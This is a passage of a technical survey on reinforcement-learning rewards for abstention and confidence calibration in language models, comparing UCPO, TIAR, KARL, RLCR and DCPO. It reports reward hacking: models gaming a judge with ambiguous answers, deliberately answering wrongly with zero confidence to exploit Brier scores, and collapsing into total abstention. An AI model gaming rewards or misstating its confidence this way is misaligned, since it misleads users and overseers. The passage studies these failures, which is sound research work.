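### Separating abstentions from attempts

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, argue that no single payoff suits both easy and hard questions. They analyze GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, r₀ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which set the threshold at r₀. Their first objection is that abstentions get a negative advantage when the model is doing well, so training suppresses doubt. They show that this happens in a group when

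P_correct > r₀/(1 − r₀) · P_wrong

where P_correct and P_wrong are the shares of correct and wrong responses. Rearranged, the condition is that the accuracy of the group's attempts exceeds r₀, the answering threshold. This is the rule given earlier for the sign of an abstention's advantage, and it is what a designer who chose those payoffs asked for.

The objection has more force if responses to the same question differ in reliability. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time overall, but its reasoning stalls in one response out of ten, leaving it only a 20% chance of being right. If r₀ is 0.8, it should abstain when it stalls and answer otherwise. With mean-only advantages, the baseline cancels on average at each point in the reasoning. The average update on a stalled response therefore favors abstaining, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2, even though the abstention's advantage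 is negative. But early in training, the model may not yet treat stalled and successful reasoning differently. The average update then discourages abstaining, because 0.8 is less than the overall accuracy of 0.9, and the model may stop abstaining before it learns the distinction.

Such differences between responses do occur. When Mohamadi and colleagues took the model they had trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again each time it abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its abstentions therefore came after one failed line of reasoning on a puzzle it could solve.

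The second objection in *UCPO* is that on hard questions, the combined advantage of the abstentions exceeds that of the few correct answers, so the model stops attempting them. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 100% abstention while training on mathematics with r₀ at 0.5 or higher. They call this reward hacking. However, Llama's average accuracy on their five mathematics tests was only 19% before training, and a payoff of 0.5 makes abstaining the better choice whenever a model's chance of being right is below 50%, so the reward itself favored much of this abstention.

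Their method, UCPO, calculates the advantages of attempts and abstentions separately. It first compares correct and wrong answers with each other, leaving abstentions out of the mean and standard deviation. If a share p̂ of the attempts is correct, each correct answer gets

A_correct = √((1 − p̂)/p̂)

and each wrong answer gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Each abstention then gets γ · A_correct, where

γ = P_wrong/(P_abstain + P_wrong) · (1 − P_abstain) − p̂ · P_abstain

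The first term credits abstention when errors are common, and the second discourages it when the model abstains often on questions it can answer. UCPO discards groups that lack either a correct or a wrong answer. In the earlier group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantages are +2.24, −0.45 and +1.10. (For small groups, the software also blends γ with its batch average and stretches the result.)

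The attempts' advantages add up to zero, so the push on abstaining has the same sign as γ. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy on attempts, γ falls steadily as abstention becomes more common and reaches zero at exactly one abstention rate. Instead of a threshold, then, each question has a target rate. Solving for γ = 0, and ignoring the adjustments for small groups, gives these values:

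| Accuracy on attempts | Abstention rate at which the push is zero |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 22% |

Mixing answers and abstentions on the same question makes sense only if the model abstains when its answer is least likely to be right. If all its answers to a question were equally reliable, either always answering or always abstaining would do at least as well as the mixture, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. In that case, a model that mixed the two would withhold some answers that are right 90% of the time and keep guessing on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

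Zeng and colleagues report precision on attempted questions and an F1 score that combines precision with overall accuracy. The next table shows the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers for Llama, calculated from these two metrics. It also shows the average reward each model would receive if the reward for abstaining were 0.5, as it was when the fixed-reward model was trained.

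| Test | Accuracy before training | Fixed payoff of 0.5 | UCPO | Average reward, fixed | Average reward, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 46% | 16 / 72 / 12 | 45 / 26 / 29 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| AMC | 16% | 4 / 83 / 13 | 18 / 36 / 46 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Minerva | 16% | 6 / 79 / 16 | 16 / 30 / 54 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| OlympiadBench | 15% | 2 / 88 / 10 | 14 / 47 / 39 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

On MATH-500, the easiest test, UCPO scored higher than the fixed-reward model even under the fixed reward, so the fixed-reward model did abstain too much there. On the three harder tests, the fixed-reward model scored higher under that reward because it abstained more. Always abstaining would have scored 0.5, higher than either model. UCPO preserved Llama's ability to attempt hard problems. Most of those attempts were wrong, though the ability may still be useful in itself.

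Some of UCPO's gains in precision also come from answering fewer questions. On MMLU-Redux2, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Llama answered 83% of questions after training with a fixed payoff of 0.5, and 79% of those answers were right. With UCPO, it answered 74%, and 81% were right. The share of questions answered fell by about 9 percentage points, and the share answered correctly fell by about 5. Judged by a payoff of 0.5, the model trained with UCPO abstained too often.

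The strongest evidence for UCPO comes from AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes questions a model should decline, such as ones with missing information. On five multiple-choice subsets, UCPO abstained on 61% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 40% for a fixed payoff of 0.5. About 67% of abstentions were justified under both methods. In a separate test, removing the adaptive γ raised Llama's abstention rate to about 80% on both mathematics and general questions.

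### Paying more for abstaining on harder questions

*TIAR* starts from the ternary reward and argues that abstaining should be rewarded more on harder questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − q and gives up an expected gain of q. *TIAR* therefore sets the reward for abstaining to the difference, 1 − 2q, which is +1 when the model always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time and −1 when it always succeeds.

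Under this reward, abstaining beats answering when

1 − 2q > 2q − 1

which holds when q is below 0.5, the same threshold as before. What changes is the strength of the incentive. With the original payoff of 0, abstaining is better by 1 − 2q, and with the new payoff it is better by 2(1 − 2q), twice as much. The paper says that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult. But q already enters through the expected reward of answering, so the new payoff counts the question's difficulty twice.

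As described earlier, putting this payoff directly into GRPO's rewards also disturbs the advantages of correct and wrong answers, which the paper calls the coupling problem. TIAR avoids it by calculating GRPO's advantages from the ordinary ternary rewards and then adjusting only the abstentions:

A_abstain + λ(1 − 2p̂)

In this formula, λ is the strength of the adjustment, not the wrong-answer penalty, and p̂ is again the accuracy of the group's attempts. With ternary payoffs, 1 − 2p̂ has the same sign as an abstention's advantage, so the adjustment can increase the size of that advantage but never reverse its sign. In the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, setting λ = 1 raises each abstention's advantage from +0.71 to +1.37.

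*TIAR* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 656 training questions from CRAG and 20 training steps. On AbstentionBench, Llama with λ = 1 had a higher abstention F1 score than the ternary baseline on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would win on at least that many about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%.

The test of different adjustment strengths also suggests that chance differences between runs are large. Accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, was 54% at λ = 0, 37% at λ = 0.3 and 56% at λ = 0.5. The paper concludes that a small adjustment destabilizes training. Noise is a simpler explanation, because each setting was run only once, with the same random seed, and there is no obvious reason why a setting between two that work should fail. According to the abstract, TIAR has the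 best F1 scores in five of six categories, but in the results table it has the highest score outright in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen.

### Using the group to judge what the model knows

KARL, the two-stage method from Gao and colleagues, addresses outdated labels by using the current group of responses to judge what the model knows. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn +1, while abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

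Because the test requires only one correct answer out of eight, a question with q = 0.2 passes it 83% of the time if the model attempts an answer in every response. The implied threshold, which is the q at which the average push on abstaining is zero after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, therefore depends on how often the model answers. With groups of eight, it is about 0.22 when the model answers nearly every time. It approaches 0.5 when the model rarely answers, because a group with few attempts is less likely to contain a correct one. The reward thus favors answering at first and becomes more favorable to abstention as the model abstains more often.

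*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that, for the diversity bonus described earlier, the division can move the point where training settles by up to 0.19. Here the division has little effect when the model nearly always answers, since the threshold would be 0.20 without it.

The threshold also depends on group size. For a model that nearly always answers, it is about 0.33 with groups of four and 0.14 with groups of sixteen, so larger groups should produce less abstention. Gao and colleagues measured abstention rates of 57%, 41% and 42% with groups of four, eight and sixteen. The drop from four to eight fits the calculation, but abstention should have fallen again with groups of sixteen.

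The next table compares KARL with GRPO under the fixed ternary reward, again as percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. BioASQ contains biomedical questions and was not part of the training data.

| | NaturalQuestions, Llama-3.1-8B | BioASQ, Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
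| Fixed ternary | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL answered more questions than the fixed reward did, and for Llama most of the additional answers were right, about 60% on NaturalQuestions and 77% on BioASQ. Both rates are above the fixed reward's threshold of 0.5, so the Llama model trained on that reward was abstaining more often than the threshold called for. Across two models and four question sets, KARL scored higher on correct answers minus wrong ones in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where only about 43% of the additional answers were right.

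This advantage holds only when wrong answers don't lose too many points. For Llama, the fixed-reward model is better when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points on NaturalQuestions or 3.4 on BioASQ.

The improvement also seems to come mostly from the first training stage, in which half the questions had a binary reward. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's abstention reward from the start, Llama's result on NaturalQuestions, given earlier, was close to its result with the fixed reward. They did not try following the partly binary first stage with a fixed ternary reward, so it is unclear whether the adaptive reward improves on a fixed one after that stage.

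The method also needs questions that the model cannot answer. After training only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on just 0.5% of test questions and answered 51% wrongly. Training on questions it initially got right about 10% of the time worked almost as well as the standard mix.

Another problem arose when one judge model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining. The trained model learned to write ambiguous responses that could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. Gao and colleagues prevented this by using fixed rules to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

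### The methods side by side

A fixed reward already makes abstention depend on difficulty, so adaptive rewards are not needed for that. They more plausibly help by keeping the model answering while it learns, though a fixed reward may do the same if the first stage of training is generous toward answering.

In the table, σ is the group's standard deviation, and the payoffs are for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Changes in errors and coverage are relative to the model before training unless otherwise noted.

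| Method | Payoffs | Implied threshold | Advantage | Models | Errors and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (Wei and colleagues) | +1 / 0 / −1 | 0.5 | (r − mean)/σ | Llama and Qwen, 3B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with web pages: errors 43.5% to 19.4%, coverage 92% to 76% |
| Reinforced Hesitation (Mohamadi and colleagues) | +1 / 0 / −λ | λ/(1 + λ) | r − mean | Qwen3-1.7B | λ from 1 to 5: errors below 2%, against about 15% with no penalty; coverage of harder puzzles 5% to 40% |
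| Varied abstention payoff (Jha and colleagues) | +1 / r₀ / −1 | (1 + r₀)/2 | (r − mean)/σ | Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen-3-4B | Qwen at r₀ = 0.3: errors 27% to 10%, coverage 93% to 59%; Granite stops answering |
| UCPO (Zeng and colleagues) | 1 / set by γ / 0 | None; a target abstention rate for each question | Attempts normalized among themselves; abstentions get γ · A_correct | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and 32B | Llama on MATH-500: errors 54% to 29%, coverage 100% to 74% |
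| TIAR (*TIAR*) | +1 / 0 / −1, adjusted after normalization | 0.5 | (r − mean)/σ, plus λ(1 − 2p̂) for abstentions | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | No clear difference from TruthRL in abstention F1 or accuracy |
| KARL (Gao and colleagues) | +1 / −1 / −1 if any response is correct; otherwise +1 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer | About 0.22 to 0.5 with groups of eight | (r − mean)/σ | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Llama on NaturalQuestions: errors 55% to 17%, coverage 94% to 59% |

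## Training the model to report its confidence

All the methods above make the model choose between answering and abstaining during training. The alternative is to have it answer every question and also report a probability c that its answer is right. Software then compares c with a cutoff t and shows "I don't know" in place of any answer whose c is below t. An answer with c = 0.7 passes a cutoff of 0.5 but not one of 0.95. Changing the cutoff doesn't require retraining the model, but as He and colleagues note, the reported probabilities don't determine when to abstain without this outside rule.

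The cutoff works as intended only if c matches q, so the designer needs a reward that is highest when the model reports q.

### Scores that make an honest report pay best

Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A proper scoring rule gives its highest expected score to a report of c = q. The two most common ones are:

- the Brier score, −(y − c)²
- the logarithmic score, which is log c if the answer is correct and log(1 − c) if it is wrong

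The expected Brier score is

−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = −(c − q)² − q(1 − q)

The reported confidence c affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when c = q and negative otherwise. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c). Its derivative with respect to c is q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), which is positive below c = q and negative above it, so the maximum is again at c = q.

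Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. The table gives the expected scores of several reports when q is 0.7, and includes the negative absolute difference, −|y − c|, for comparison.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.30 |

Scoring by absolute difference rewards the model most for reporting certainty, because the expected reward is linear in the reported confidence c and is therefore highest at one end of the range. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does, and its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1.

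### Why the answer has to earn something too

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can affect the outcome it is predicting, because it chooses the answer. If its answer is right with probability q and it reports q as its confidence, its expected Brier score is −q(1 − q). This is −0.21 at q = 0.3 and 0 at q = 0, so a model that would be right 30% of the time can score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues show that whenever q is below 1/2, a small drop in accuracy raises the score if the model reports its confidence honestly.

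Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

y − (y − c)²

If the model honestly reports q, its chance of being right, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for any bounded proper score if the reward for correctness is large enough. It does not hold for the logarithmic score, whatever the weight on correctness. With equal weights on correctness and the logarithmic score, a model whose q is below about 0.27 can increase its expected reward by becoming less accurate.

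Under this formula, a written "I don't know" that the checker marks wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence, while an attempt reported with honest confidence q earns q² on average. At q = 0.1, attempting is better by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under a binary reward. RLCR still favors attempting, but the advantage is tiny on questions the model will almost certainly get wrong, and the confidence cutoff hides those attempts anyway.

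In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how often models exploit these weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mean-only advantages and several rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, split by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
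| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR's reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score at double weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, so the model was mostly giving up on questions it had little chance of answering correctly. Some responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. Doubling the weight also reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed it on the easier BigMath. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when a model finds the exploit. RLCR's own weighting lowered accuracy by at most about two points on any of these sets.

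### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what could be wrong, and then gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Training used groups of 32 responses, mean-only advantages and no KL penalty. The comparison model was trained the same way but with a binary reward, and the researchers asked for its confidence only at test time.

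To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The AUC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
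| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets, binary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model can get a calibration error of zero by reporting its average accuracy every time, so RLCR's low error of 0.03 doesn't show that its reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A cutoff applied to constant reports would show every answer or hide every answer. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the reported confidence, is a better check. On HotpotQA, always reporting the average accuracy of 0.621 would give a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR got 0.21. RLCR's reports are therefore right on average but only modestly informative about individual answers.

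Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the binary-reward model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

In a second set of runs, on mathematics, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7%, against 72.9% for the binary reward). A separate classifier, trained to judge the binary-reward model's answers, had the same calibration error and separated right from wrong answers better (AUC 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR), though it requires a second large model. A short round of fine-tuning on analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUC to the classifier's level, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

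Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence reports were consistent. When a model gives several different answers to a question that has one right answer, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, where the model still assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

### The same reward as an average over cutoffs

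RLCR's reward turns out to be an abstention reward in disguise. Suppose a user with cutoff t gets y − t from an answer and 0 from an abstention. A correct answer is then worth 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, so answering pays exactly when q exceeds t. The software shows the answer if c is at least t. For a given report, the payoff averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 is

∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = yc − c²/2

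Doubling this gives 2yc − c². Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and so

y − (y − c)² = y − y² + 2yc − c² = 2yc − c²

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives that the two are the same from the equivalent payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This paper is also the source of the ERT method, which failed to respond to stated thresholds.

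This also explains why honest reports score best on average. Showing an answer benefits users whose cutoff is below q and hurts users whose cutoff is above it, so reporting c = q shows the answer to exactly the users who benefit. If q is 0.6 and the model reports 0.9, users with cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9 also see the answer and lose on average. Their combined loss, after doubling, is 0.3² = 0.09, which is the (c − q)² term in the expected Brier score.

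Weighting some cutoffs more than others produces other scores. With the payoffs Kalai and colleagues proposed, +1 for a correct answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, the average over cutoffs is c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that favors both honest reports and correct answers is a weighted average of this kind, plus possibly a fixed bonus for being right.

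Putting all the weight on a single cutoff, t, gives the fixed ternary reward of the earlier sections. The reward then depends only on whether the reported confidence is above or below t, so the model has no reason to distinguish 0.3 from 0.1 if both are below t. Che and colleagues simulated a similar reward by making the Brier score constant below the cutoff. The reports moved toward the cutoff and stayed there.

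The ERT paper trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, using the averaged reward. This reward reflects every cutoff t for each response, whereas ERT draws one random t per prompt. On AIME 2024, the model had a smoothed calibration error of 0.032 and an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.223 and 0.877 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was also higher (75.5% against 70.5%), but the test has only 30 problems.

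The result on factual questions, which the model was not trained on, is weaker than the paper suggests. On SimpleQA, calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which the paper describes as on par with some frontier models. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so reporting zero confidence every time would have given an error of about 0.06. The rise in AUC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that some of the training carried over to factual questions.

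PPO also produces a confidence estimate as a by-product. Its value network learns to predict the final reward by minimizing squared error. When the reward is 1 or 0, this error is the Brier score. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard problems, the network's last prediction had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the model's written confidence reports. On SimpleQA, the network's calibration error was 0.67, worse than that of the written reports.

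### What dividing by the spread does to reported probabilities

Proper scores depend on the exact size of rewards, so they are poorly suited to standard GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec ran their gene experiment, discussed earlier, both with this division and with only the mean subtracted. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was about the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without it.

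Their synthetic experiment has 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, and a minimal model that picks one of 99 probabilities for each category. Calibration error was 0.002 without the division and 0.239 with it. The error was higher with the division because the model settled on 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and on 0.99 for every category above, so no cutoff on the reported probability can separate a 55% category from a 95% one.

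The reason is the same cancellation that removed λ from two-outcome groups. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the responses in a group report 0.7 while the other half report 0.9. All of them face the same outcome. Under the logarithmic score that Bereket and Leskovec used, a report of 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than a report of 0.7 when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. If the event happens in seven of ten such groups, the differences add up to 1.76 − 3.30 = −1.54, so mean-only advantages favor the honest report of 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage +1 or −1. The 0.9 report then gets +1 in seven groups and −1 in three, so training favors it.

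Real groups contain more than two different reports, so the effect is less extreme. Bereket and Leskovec approximate the update by dividing each outcome's share by the spread of rewards under that outcome. When the reports cover the whole range evenly, the two spreads are equal and the update is nearly right. As the reports gather above 0.5, the spread of rewards when the event doesn't happen grows, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence and pushes the reports even higher.

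*AlphaBet* (October 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. For large groups, the divided update behaves as if outcome k had a probability proportional to

q_k / σ_k

where q_k is its true probability given the evidence the model has gathered, and σ_k is the spread of scores among the responses if k occurs. Say the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the update aims at about 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07, which is overconfident. With the spreads reversed, it aims at 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, and the least likely outcome now comes first. The distortion can therefore sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes. The formula describes a single update from the current policy, not where a whole training run ends.

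Both papers study forecasts of outside events, where one outcome applies to the whole group. When a model reports confidence in its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong answers. The calculation applies directly only to groups that are all right or all wrong. The size of the bias in mixed groups remains unclear, and the results from Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues don't show it because both dropped the division.

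### More weight on being right

Che and colleagues propose confidence reports as the remedy for the collapse they found. Their reward is

αy + 1 − (y − c)²

where α is the weight on correctness and the constant 1 has no effect on training. RLCR corresponds to α = 1. They argue for a higher weight, and the reason is easiest to see from how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one when both come with the same report. The difference is α − 1 + 2c.

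| Stated confidence | Binary reward | Brier alone (α = 0) | RLCR (α = 1) | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

At α = 1, a model that honestly reports low confidence earns almost nothing extra for a right answer. At c = 0 it earns nothing extra, so a model that is always wrong and always reports c = 0 has no incentive to improve. Any α above 1 gives it one. RLCR kept its accuracy on HotpotQA, so the missing incentive is probably a concern mainly for questions a model almost never gets right.

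Training the model to report its confidence avoids the collapse because the model never stops answering during training. The push on the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the chance that the answer is correct. This push lacks the factor p(1 − p), which vanished when the model stopped attempting questions. If c drops to 0 on a question with q = 0.95, the push back up is 1.9, the largest possible for that question. In the simulations where the ternary reward led the model to answer nothing, applying the cutoff to the trained reports led it to answer 3.4%, 24.6% and 44.2% of questions, close to the best possible 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9%.

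They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the mix of questions that had caused the collapse. In three runs, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and mean squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a mean squared error of 0.05.

These numbers show that the collapse is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the reports. If the accuracy and error figures for the smaller model cover the same questions, reporting 0.69 every time would have given an error of 0.21, slightly lower than the error after training. Che and colleagues blame how they read out the confidence. A linear probe computed it from the model's activations after the question, so the model never wrote a number.

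That choice also matters for the theory, because the proof treats c as a number that training can adjust smoothly. A written confidence is a sampled token, so a model that has settled on a few numbers might not learn to use others, just as a model that never abstains can't learn to abstain.

### Separate credit for the answer and the report

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward for both accuracy and calibration works badly whatever its weights. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy and the update that reduces calibration error point in partly opposite directions. Confident responses are more often correct, so making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, and lowering average confidence makes correct responses less likely.

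The proof that accuracy and calibration conflict assumes that each response has a fixed confidence, so the model can lower its confidence only by giving different responses. A model that writes its confidence at the end can keep the answer and change the stated confidence. The conflict is therefore about the path training takes, and it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof that the best policy is both accurate and calibrated. RLCR applies the same advantage to every token, so the reasoning behind a correct answer gets less credit when the stated confidence is badly chosen.

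Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) computes one advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens, based only on correctness, and another for the confidence tokens, based only on the reported confidence. This should also stop the model from exploiting the confidence score by answering wrongly on purpose, since that score doesn't directly affect how the answer tokens are trained.

The confidence reward is −|c − target|, where the target combines the response's own correctness with the accuracy of its group. Ma and colleagues include the group because the correctness of a single response is a noisy estimate of q. The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages over five mathematics tests.

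| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO without the group's accuracy | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without the response's own correctness | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for separate credit because it changes only that. The comparison with RLCR is harder to interpret. RLCR's losses were largest on the two AIME tests, which are small. It scored 32.8% and 24.1% on them, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for correctness-only training, and it lost nothing on the much easier MATH-500. That pattern also fits the weak incentive at low confidence in the table of weights above, so raising α might have fixed the losses without separating credit.

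DCPO's reward uses an absolute difference, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper score. Ma and colleagues' optimality theorem assumes a proper score. Suppose the target gives equal weight to the group and the response, q is 0.7, and the model can't tell which of its responses are right. The target is about 0.85 for correct responses and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the best report is 0.85, where 70% of the targets are. DCPO also still divides by the standard deviation, separately for each advantage. Its calibration was good anyway, so neither problem seems to have mattered much on these tests.

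### What a stated confidence measures

A cutoff can separate two answers only if the model reports different confidence in them. Ma and colleagues found that confidence reports collapsed toward extreme values under RLCR, and that nearly all were close to 1 after correctness-only training. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the released model Gemma 4 31B reported 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. If a model reports only 50% or 90%, a user who sets the cutoff at 60% gets the same answers as one who sets it at 85%.

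Kumaran's main finding raises a more basic objection. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. It was later shown its answer and chose whether to commit to it for a user or abstain. Kumaran compared how well the confidence rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

Across four models and two datasets, stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It predicted the model's later choice better, with AUCs typically 0.13 higher when the model picked from labeled confidence levels and 0.20 higher when it gave a number. Confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, and it predicted the later choice and correctness almost equally well. Four reasoning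 models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

A model's stated confidence seems to partly express its readiness to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is good. The fact that confidence predicts abstention doesn't establish this, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low would show the same pattern even if its confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct.

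Kumaran did not train any of these models to report confidence. Training with a proper score rewards reported confidence only for tracking correctness. The higher AUCs after training with RLCR and with the averaged reward suggest that this training works, at least on familiar kinds of question. Running Kumaran's two-stage test on a model trained this way would show whether its readiness to commit still affects the confidence it reports, even if that confidence is a better estimate of correctness.

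## Calibration and abstention measured after training

Training can simultaneously make a model more accurate, more confident and less willing to abstain, so researchers need to measure each separately. They commonly use four measures. Token-probability calibration compares the probability that a model assigns to its answer, often the letter of a multiple-choice option, with how often answers given that probability are right. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80% sure". The abstention rate is the share of questions that the model declines, and the error rate among attempts is the share of its answers that are wrong.

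Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its abstention rate is 40% and its error rate among attempts is 25%. If further training makes it answer the other 40 and it gets 10 of them right, its accuracy over all questions rises from 45% to 55%, but its error rate among attempts also rises, from 25% to 45%. Both changes may occur without any change in the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

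### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) from the previous section works for token probabilities as well as for stated confidence. It weights the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin by the bin's share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m. With ten answers in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

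| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.16. If all ten answers go into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE drops to 0.12 because the underconfidence in the middle row cancels some of the overconfidence in the other rows. Since ECE depends on the bins and papers use different ones, small differences between their results mean little.

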